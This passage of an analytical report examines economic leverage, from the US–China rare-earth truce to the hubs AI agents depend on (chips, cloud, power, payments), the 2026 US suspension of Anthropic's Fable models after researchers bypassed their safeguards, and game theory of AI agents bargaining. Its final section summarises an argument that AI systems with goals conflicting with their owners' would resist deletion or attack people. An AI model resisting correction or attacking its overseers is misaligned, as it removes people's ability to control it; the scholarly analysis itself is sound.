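China went much further on 9 October, adding five more rare earths to the list and claiming authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done with semiconductors. President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. Neither side fully carried out its threat. At a meeting in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year. The White House said China would also buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. In return, the United States cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 percent and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries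 of blacklisted firms.

China gave up its newest means of pressure but kept the April licences in force, which it had already used successfully. The seven metals that still need these licences include dysprosium and terbium, which are especially important for high-performance magnets, as Global Rift notes.

The truce narrowly survived 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November, the day before its suspension of the controls was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. China then extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It kept its ban on sales to American military users. BigGo Finance's *US, China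 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed about $60 billion of tariff reductions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The summit ended without changes to tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

Each side has delivered only part of what the other wanted. By late November, China was on course to meet its soybean promise for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said of China's negotiators that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." Delivering slowly leaves China something to withhold if the other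 side breaks its word, so short extensions and partial deliveries make sense even if China wants the truce to last.

The controls fairly clearly helped China get tariffs reduced and some American restrictions suspended, but they did not give it control over American policy. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States could also do China considerable harm, which probably restrained China in October 2025. Their relationship is closer to that of two parties with different means of hurting each other than to that of Hub and User.

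The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, but a missing magnet worth a few dollars can delay a car worth tens of thousands. Liu and Yang's main measure sorts all goods into 21 broad groups, so it would barely reflect this kind of dependence.

Replacing China as a supplier of rare earths will take years, but its export controls have given its customers a reason to try. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and to guarantee the company a minimum price for ten years.

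### What depends on the parties being states

Some of these findings may not apply to parties without armies. The studies of conflict measure threats and uses of military force, which an AI agent that rents compute doesn't have. Liu and Yang also found that trade power was more strongly related to diplomatic contact where one country was much better armed than the other. Economic leverage alone might therefore have less effect than the average figures suggest, though the relation remained when they allowed for differences in military spending.

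Pride and domestic politics probably explain many of the refusals. A leader who gives in to a foreign threat may lose office, and citizens may accept hardship for independence, as many did in Belgrade in 1941. An AI agent that cared only about its owner's profits would have less reason to hold out, so the failure rate of sanctions may be a poor guide to how often such an agent would refuse. Similarly, the evidence that governments build up trade power when relations worsen comes from elections, and AI agents have no voters to replace them. An owner could still suddenly make a friendly agent hostile by changing its instructions.

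The absence of a common authority may matter most. Liu and Yang repeated their test on the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union in 2000, and found that lopsided dependence between them had no clear effect on how often they dealt with each other. The effect was much stronger between these countries and outsiders. EU members share courts and rules that limit what they can do to each other's trade. Two AI agents whose owners are subject to the same courts might be more like France and Belgium than the United States and China, if a court could act before the weaker agent had to give in.

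## Which hubs do AI agents depend on, and who controls them?

AI agents in the same city may be subject to the same courts, but they often depend on foreign suppliers to keep running. An agent in Paris may use an American model that runs on Taiwanese chips, and no French judge can order the American or Taiwanese government to keep supplying them. People and companies control every important hub in that chain, though AI systems already handle some of the operations for them.

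### Compute

AI agents depend on several layers of companies for compute. Most agents use a model that belongs to a developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer runs its models in data centres, which it often rents from a cloud company. The calculations are done by specialised chips called AI accelerators, most of which Nvidia designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them and joins them to fast memory chips, a step known as advanced packaging. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

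Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these layers using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is Hirschman's measure without the square root. The index reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market, and US agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Use of frontier models, the most capable ones, scores about 1,150, the same as a market split equally among about nine firms (10,000 ÷ 1,150 = 8.7). Cloud services score 1,410, with the top three companies holding 63 percent. The fast memory, which only three firms make, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it, and EUV machines score 10,000.

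An agent can choose among many models, but nearly all of them depend on the same few factories. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that models from different developers may run on the same cloud, so an agent's backup model could fail along with its main one.

The score for models probably overstates how easy switching is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its users are likely to be good at switching, and the figures leave out customers who deal directly with the company that makes a model.

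The market also looks much more concentrated when measured by country instead of by firm. Based on where developers are located, the index for frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because almost all the developers are now in the United States or China. A customer dropped by one American developer can switch to one of several others, but a government order could cover all the American developers at once, like the joint threats in Clayton and colleagues' model.

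The chip supply chain starts with metals such as gallium, which some chips need in tiny amounts. China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium. Akimitsu notes that controlling such an input gives little power over chip prices. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9 percent more. But nobody can make the chip without gallium, so the useful threat is to withhold it. Akimitsu also finds that China's position comes from its refineries rather than its geology, since gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could produce it if they built the capacity.

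The time this takes varies widely between layers. A well-prepared agent can switch to another model within hours, but a new data centre takes a year or more to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, and mass production there began in late 2024. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in volume only in 2019. Market shares also change, though slowly. The common figure that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips, which Akimitsu repeats, dates from 2021, before the Arizona factory opened.

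Compute can't be stored, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost, but chips can be stored and they work for years. A company that replaces a fifth of its chips every year would still have 80 percent of its compute a year after its supplier refused to sell it more. A customer who rents a model, by contrast, loses access as soon as the developer stops serving it. But some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model on their own machines.

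Developers of rented models can see the most. Their servers process everything an agent sends to the model and everything it gets back, which may include its plans and its principal's business records. Anthropic required customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A cloud company sees who rents its machines and how heavily they use them. TSMC sees orders and chip designs but learns little about what a chip is doing after delivery.

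### The US directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

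The order targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to do the same in every region. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Anthropic had a complete chokepoint effect, but its panopticon effect was too weak for it to single out foreigners. If it had known who its users were, it could have excluded only the people the order covered, and obeying would have harmed the company much less.

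The government gave few reasons and did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but apparently never to keep a product from every foreigner.

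A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. They had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available again the next day.

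Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of compute for testing. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of this the government won through leverage. The order gave Anthropic a strong reason to be generous, but the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and described the promises as partly a continuation of that work.

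The immediate harm to buyers was probably small. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. Anthropic's older models also kept working. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, was right that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but his statement makes the damage sound greater than it can have been in so short a time. The losses may have been larger in cybersecurity, where Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) found much frustration.

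Buyers reacted more strongly to the possibility of another shutdown. Gartner, a consultancy, advised companies to list every process that depended on a single model and, for each one, to choose a fallback or plan for people to take over. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported renewed interest in open models that companies can run themselves. European politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. About 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing comes from outside the EU, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). In October, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute repeated the call, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

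Independence is hard to pay for. On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, but it had not settled how to finance its plans. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most countries cannot afford to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but can more realistically control where a model runs and what data it receives. Still, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that such orders may increase US leverage in the short term but reduce it in the long term if allies turn elsewhere. China's rare-earth controls gave customers a similar reason to look for other suppliers.

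### The November rule on rented chips

Withholding chips works more slowly than switching off a model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced AI chips now require a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

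Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The forecast comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule was only about two weeks old in early December, so it is not yet clear how much access Moonshot will lose.

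Even after a complete loss, Moonshot would stay in business with its existing models and whatever chips it has in China, but it would fall behind. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, a lab whose training runs stayed the same size would use a quarter as much compute as the leaders after one year, and a sixteenth after two.

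The rule also can't recall anything Moonshot has already released. The lab announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of that month. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found the model well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks but ahead of any earlier open-weight model. The American government could switch off Fable in an evening because every copy sat on servers that Anthropic controlled or could have cut off, but nobody has that control over a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

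### Anthropic and Windsurf

Companies also cut each other off without government involvement. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, whose AI coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf rushed to find other suppliers of Claude, offered a discount on a Google model, and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts.

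Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic also competed with its customer Windsurf through its own coding tool, Claude Code, and could hope to keep some of Windsurf's users when it dropped the company. It therefore risked losing even less than Windsurf's share of its sales.

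Anthropic does not seem to have demanded anything, so this was a refusal to deal rather than an attempt at coercion. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf got Claude back. Mohan could have done little to prevent the cut except turn down OpenAI. A future supplier might well threaten a similar cut to influence whom its customers merge with.

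### Electricity

A data centre normally has only one local grid to connect to, so the grid's operator has a monopoly over that site even if many generating companies compete. The operator has the most influence before the data centre opens, because regulators generally make it hard to disconnect a paying customer.

Connecting to the grid can take years. From 2022, the Irish grid operator accepted almost no new data centres around Dublin. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that the grid in parts of West London, where many data centres have opened along the M4 motorway, became so congested that some housing developers heard they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centres were only part of the cause there, but the case shows that a country can have enough electricity and still be unable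 to deliver it to a particular area.

Extra electricity supply is also slow to arrive. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent.

A company can generate its own power. xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 and ran it partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for the grid. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match the maximum power they request. The regulator wanted to protect the grid, but the rule also makes these data centres much better able to keep running if the grid fails. A typical data centre has batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a day or two.

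The grid operator knows how much power a data centre uses and when. It might notice a large training run starting, but it can't tell what the model is learning or which agents are using the machines.

Nobody appears to have cut off a data centre's electricity to extract a concession from an AI company. But a 2025 Texas law requires large new users, including data centres, to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected during power shortages. An agent running in one of these data centres could lose its compute when cold weather causes a shortage, even if nobody is in a dispute with the AI company.

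### Payments

AI agents usually pay with accounts that belong to people or companies. With a card, the agent gives the seller a *token*, a number that stands in for the card and can carry limits such as a maximum amount. The seller's payment processor sends the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account and approves or declines. Any of these parties can stop the purchase by refusing it, and the agent's principal can cancel the token.

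In 2025 several companies published rules for purchases by AI agents, mainly so that sellers could tell an authorised agent from a fraudulent one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what the principal allowed the agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard introduced tokens for agents, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a protocol for buying things inside a chatbot. These systems make it easier for agents to pay, but do not reduce agents' dependence on banks and card networks. They may also give the companies that process a payment more information, since a record of the principal's instructions can list the goods as well as the price.

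Agents can pay without the card networks by using stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. Under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, a server answers an agent's request with a price, the agent sends stablecoins, and the server delivers the data or service. The agent needs no card or bank account of its own.

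An agent that pays in stablecoins still depends on the issuer. Tether and Circle issued more than four fifths of all dollar stablecoins at the end of 2025, and both can freeze tokens in someone else's wallet. In August 2022, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hid where cryptocurrency came from, Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the listed addresses. Everyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, so the issuer sees no more of them than anyone else. But a competitor who learns which wallet belongs to an agent can also follow its spending.

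The card networks are also highly concentrated. In a 2024 antitrust suit, the US Justice Department put Visa's share of American debit payments at more than 60 percent. A new card network needs much less equipment than a chip factory, but network effects protect the existing networks.

Russia built a partial replacement for Visa and Mastercard. In March 2014 the two networks stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. The Russian government set up a national processor that July and ordered the networks to route domestic payments through it, which they were doing by mid-2015. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops. A government could make its own banks join a replacement within about a year, but not foreign banks. A private company whose agents had lost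 access to cards would have no power to make any bank join.

### The hubs compared

| Hub | Concentration | Time to replace | Can users store it? | What the controller sees | How soon a refusal hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Largest provider has 19% of use on OpenRouter | Hours to switch if prepared | Only if the weights are public | Requests and answers | At once |
| Cloud data centres | Top three have 63% | A year or more to build | No | Who rents, and how much they use | At once |
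| Chip fabrication and packaging | TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging | Four years or more | Yes, chips last for years | Orders and designs | Months to years |
| EUV machines | ASML has 100% | More than a decade | Yes, but they need servicing | Where the machines are and how they run | Months to years |
| Grid connection | Usually one local operator | Several years, less with on-site turbines | For a day or two | How much power, and when | At once for running sites, years for planned ones |
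| Card networks | Visa has over 60% of US debit payments | About a year at home with state help, far longer abroad | Money yes, the service no | Payer, seller, amount and time | Within seconds |
| Stablecoins | Two issuers have over 80% | Quick to issue, slow to gain acceptance | Yes, but issuers can freeze them | All transfers, as everyone can | At once |

Whoever controls chip fabrication can threaten an agent's growth but not its immediate work, because customers can keep using the chips they have. That gives customers months to look for substitutes, lobby or go to court. They are unlikely to find a substitute in that time, so the threat can stay credible for years. The threat suits a government that wants to hold a rival back, but it is nearly useless for getting a quick concession.

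A payment network can hurt an agent within seconds by refusing a payment, before any court could help, and whoever controls the network knows enough about each payment to choose a target precisely. If the agent has a second card from another network, the harm may last no longer than the refusal. Paying its cloud provider months in advance would make the agent safer from its bank but more exposed to the provider, which would already have its money.

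Losing grid power stops a data centre almost as quickly as losing the ability to pay stops a purchase, and replacing that power can take nearly as long as building a chip factory. But the grid operator is usually a regulated company that knows little about individual agents. It can cut off a building and every agent inside, but it would have trouble cutting off a single agent, which whoever controls the model or the cloud account can do easily.

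### What the controllers depend on

Each company that controls a hub also depends on suppliers. Anthropic needs cloud companies, Nvidia needs TSMC, and TSMC needs ASML. ASML gets the mirrors for its EUV machines from a single German company, Zeiss, and makes the machines' light sources in California. The American parts help explain why the United States has so much influence over a Dutch company. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship its first EUV machine to China.

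Every party in the chain depends on another. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores only about eleven days' worth of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the factories that supply most of the world's AI chips. Some of those chips go to data centres in countries that sell Taiwan its gas. The dependence is therefore circular but very unequal, because a power plant can go without new AI chips for much longer than a chip factory can go without power.

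Hub controllers also depend on their customers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two buyers provided 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia would have been very reluctant to drop either. A small company that buys a few hundred chips has no such protection. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, so the industry as a whole matters a great deal to grid operators there, even if no single agent does.

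Stablecoin issuers depend on the banking system they seem to bypass. In March 2023 Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The price of its dollar token fell below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the deposits. An agent holding the token would have temporarily lost money even if it had avoided banks entirely.

### Where AI already operates part of a hub

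The people and companies that own these hubs decide whom to serve, but they have delegated a surprising number of smaller decisions:

- **Compute.** Since 2018 a Google AI system has directly controlled the cooling in some of the company's data centres, and engineers can take over at any time. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to servers, which by 2025 was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide compute. The agent proposed the rule, but engineers could read the code and chose to use it.
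- **Electricity.** Tesla's Autobidder software decides when large batteries buy and sell power, including one in South Australia. The battery's owner sets the goals and how much risk to take, and the software places the bids.
- **Payments.** AI systems score card payments for fraud in a fraction of a second. If a bank's computers are down, Visa can approve or decline payments for it, and since 2020 it has used a model that predicts what the bank would have done.

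Most of these systems are too narrow to count as AI agents in the full sense. The payment systems come closest to holding a hub's power, because they can refuse a particular customer without human approval. The filters on Fable 5 are smaller AI systems that similarly block requests they classify as dangerous and send them to an older model. Anthropic deliberately set these filters to stop many harmless requests too. One AI system may therefore refuse an agent's payment and another may block its question, with no person involved in either decision.

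These systems apply a policy that somebody else wrote. A fraud filter can decline a payment, but it can't offer to approve it in return for a customer list. To do that, it would need a goal that the list would help it achieve, a way to communicate with the customer, and the freedom to depart from the policy. Many AI agents already have goals and can send messages, so an owner who put one in charge of a hub would mainly be giving it the freedom to set terms.

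## What changes when the parties are AI agents rather than states?

An AI agent that could set the terms for using a hub would be able to make the same kinds of threat as a government, and each party's exposure would be calculated the same way. Unlike a country, though, software may be able to stop for a month and then carry on as before, or let a rival read exactly what it will do. Each of these differences could strengthen leverage in some conditions and restraint in others. There is no real case to study yet, so the evidence on either side is mostly argument and calculation.

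### Stopping and restarting

When Russia cut off Germany's gas, Germany used less and bought elsewhere. An AI agent that loses all its compute stops running, so it can't look for another supplier or even reply to an offer. Its owner or a copy running elsewhere would have to do that for it.

This can be expensive in a dispute over price. Hub and User settled on 44 because each could use its next-best alternative during the talks. Suppose instead that moving takes weeks, so User earns nothing until they agree, while Hub sells the same compute to the buyer who pays 28. A deal would then give the two 72 more in total than they get during the talks, and splitting that gain evenly would put the price at 64. But User would move permanently rather than pay more than 60, so the price settles at 60 and User gets 40, no more than its outside option.

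A cut-off may do less lasting harm to an agent than to a country. A country's people can't go without food until supplies return, but an agent's owner can keep a copy of its model and records, restart it months later, and lose only the earnings and customers it missed in between. This weakens the threat of a cut-off, though it may also make disputes more common, since both sides have less to lose.

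Whether an agent's owner can move it away from Hub depends largely on who holds the copy and where else it can run. If the only copy is on Hub's disks, Hub can refuse to hand it over. If the agent runs on a model that a developer rents out, the agent's owner may be able to save its records but not the model. Even if the owner has a complete copy, it is of little use if no other supplier has suitable machines free.

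### Attention

Hirschman later thought that a dependent country could often escape its dependence because the dominant country gave it little attention. A dominant AI agent could assign a copy of itself to watch each customer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems can copy themselves and work in parallel, so a shortage of chips or energy is more likely to limit them than a shortage of time. Watching every customer would still use compute.

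Suppose each of Hub's 20 customers does it a favour worth 4 a month, and would stop if it could prepare to leave without Hub noticing. If monitoring a customer takes a tenth of the compute that the customer rents, Hub loses the 2.8 a month that its next buyer would have paid for that compute. That is less than the favour is worth, so monitoring is worthwhile. If monitoring takes a fifth, Hub loses 5.6 a month and does better not to monitor.

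Watching User closely could also help Hub prevent breaks. When Hub couldn't tell whether User had prepared its software for another supplier, its best move was to demand 30, and it lost User three times out of four. If Hub could tell, it would demand 30 from an unprepared User and 5 from a prepared one, and User would comply either way. Hub's average gain would rise from 6 to 11.25 (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5). User would be no better off, because Hub would take the whole benefit of avoiding the break.

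User can run copies of itself too, and it has more at stake than Hub does. Its chances of escape probably depend on whether it can prepare where Hub can't see, for example on another supplier's machines.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose Hub and User deal only once, act at the same moment and have no court to turn to. Hub can deliver the compute or not, and User can pay or not:

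| | User pays | User doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hub delivers | Hub 3, User 3 | Hub 0, User 5 |
| Hub doesn't deliver | Hub 5, User 0 | Hub 1, User 1 |

Hub does better by not delivering, whether User pays (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). User likewise does better by not paying, whether or not Hub delivers. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if User paid and Hub delivered. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

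*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how parties can cooperate when they act through programs that can read each other's code. Each party submits a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, don't." If both submit it, the texts match, Hub delivers, User pays, and each gets 3. If User instead submits a program that never pays, the texts differ, Hub doesn't deliver, and User gets 1. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. User can believe Hub's promise to deliver, even in a single deal with no court, because User can read the code that will carry it out.

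The rule is fragile, since one extra space would make the texts differ. Later programs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though their reasoning looks circular. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the simulated choice. If that probability were 5 percent, two such programs would simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperated outright.

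Real agents are much harder to read than these programs. Language models are already fairly good at reading short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the best model was right 88 percent of the time about whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. But an AI agent's behaviour comes mostly from the billions of numbers in its model, and its partner also needs evidence that the code it reads is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study partial transparency, in which each program has only a belief about the other, for example that both come from the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

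Readable code can make unfair cooperation as stable as fair cooperation. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each party at least the payoff it could secure if the other tried to minimize it, which is 1 in this game. Suppose User always pays and Hub delivers only half the time, so Hub averages 4 and User averages 1.5. If both programs follow this arrangement and stop cooperating after any change to the other's code, User can't gain by changing its program, because it would then get only 1.

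### The race to commit first

Code can also make a threat more credible. At the posted price of 30, Hub would lose 2 a month by dropping User, so User might treat a demand for its customer list as a bluff. But suppose User can read Hub's program and see that it will drop any customer that refuses, and Hub cannot change the program. User will then hand over the list, because doing so costs it 10 and refusing would cost it 30. User could also commit first, with a program that never hands over the list. Hub would then do best to drop the demand and keep User's 30 a month.

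*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences face pressure to make commitments as early as possible. Such an agent gives in to any threat it believes, so whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Both would be better off if they learned more about each other before committing, but each has a reason to commit before the other does.

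If Hub and User both bind themselves before either has read the other's program, they stop dealing with each other, which costs Hub 2 a month and User 30. The list is worth 4 to Hub, so binding itself is worth the risk if Hub thinks the chance that User has already done so is below two thirds. User's good terms make Hub more willing to take that risk, because Hub has less to lose from a break. At a price of 44, a break would cost Hub 16 a month, so Hub would need to put the chance below one fifth.

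*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a scenario in which two AI systems each commit to demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands conflict, but it might fear that the other system would exploit the clause by demanding more.

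Both agents may even believe they are being fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two agents commit to punishing bullying but define it by different bargaining rules, and end up at war. Hub and User could easily run into a similar problem, because an even split gave a price of either 44 or 50, depending on whether they could use their alternatives during the talks. If User commits to refusing any price above 44 and Hub to refusing any price below 50, they will never trade.

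*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use." For example, a hacker who locks up a victim's data is more likely to get paid if the victim can trust the promise to restore it. The survey also warns that some threats are believable only if no human can intervene, which is a reason to delegate them to AI agents. Hub's threats are weaker if its owner can reverse its decisions every morning, so an owner who wants the leverage may give up that power.

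Commitment is most likely to help both sides if they can read each other's programs before binding themselves and would lose similar amounts if the relationship ended. It favours the stronger side if only that side can bind itself, or if that side would lose less when both commit to incompatible demands. A cloud provider can probably read its customers' programs more easily than they can read the provider's. This exposes the customers' secrets, but it may help them resist, because a commitment to refuse works only if the provider can see it.

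### Fast research and slow construction

AI agents may find substitutes faster than human engineers do. If User could adapt its software to another supplier's machines in a day, Hub would have little time to exploit the lock-in. But research is only part of replacing a hub. If a new source of chips needs one year of research and four years of construction, making the research a hundred times faster would cut the total from five years to just over four.

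Fast research would therefore shift leverage from whoever knows how to make something to whoever already has the buildings and grid connections. The shift would be smaller the more AI can also speed up construction, by designing simpler plants or running robots that build them.

The prospect of a substitute could also lead a hub's controller either to use its power sooner or to hold back. Salib and Goldstein describe the danger that a party that is strong now but expects to weaken will strike while it can. If a rival data centre will open in two years whatever Hub does, Hub may as well make its demands now. But if customers will pay for the rival only after Hub has frightened them, Hub has a reason to leave them alone.

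### Long horizons

An AI agent doesn't grow old or face elections, so it could in principle value income many years away almost as much as income today. A Hub this patient would easily resist selling User's private data, because doing so would lose it User's business for good.

Patient players can still end up with unfair terms. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency (2007)* sets out the folk theorem, a standard result that patient players who repeat a game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. As with program equilibrium, these outcomes include ones in which one side gets nearly all the gains.

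An agent may also have a shorter time horizon than its durability suggests. Developers release new models every few months, and an owner may replace the agent that runs a data centre just as often. An agent that cares only about results during its own time in charge has no more reason to protect the customer's trust than a manager who is about to leave. The prospect of one large gain can also remove a long-lived agent's reason to protect that trust. For example, Hub might learn enough from User's data to run User's business itself, and would then no longer need User.

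### Would trade give AI systems a reason for peace?

Salib and Goldstein make the most developed argument that it would. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals conflict with their owners'. Under current law the owner can delete such a system or change its goals, so the system has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, they get 1,000 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

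A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner of the fight would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which people give an AI system some compute and it designs a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. With enforceable contracts, each side gains 3 from every round of trade. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking, and they can keep trading.

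Salib and Goldstein also argue that people could still have something to offer AI systems that outperform them. For example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour but would lose $500 in fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. An AI system could likewise hire people for work it does better itself, if its compute has more valuable uses. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if people need the same scarce resource as the AI system, such as energy. It also fails if the system is so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking.

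Their model leaves out any preference for earlier gains over later ones, and they think adding one would generally just increase the number of rounds trade needs to win. But if the preference is strong enough, trade never wins. With one round a day, a gain of 3 a round is worth more than 5,000 now only to a party that values income a year away at about 80 percent or more of income today. That condition is not demanding, and faster trade would make it easier to meet.

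The model also assumes that the two sides gain equally. Each would get 1 a round without trade, so both would still gain if they split the total of 6 into 4.9 and 1.1. The party that gets 1.1 would need to value income a year away at no less than about 92 percent of income today to prefer trade to an attack. Peace is possible even when the gains are very unequal, but the party with the worse terms has less reason to keep it.

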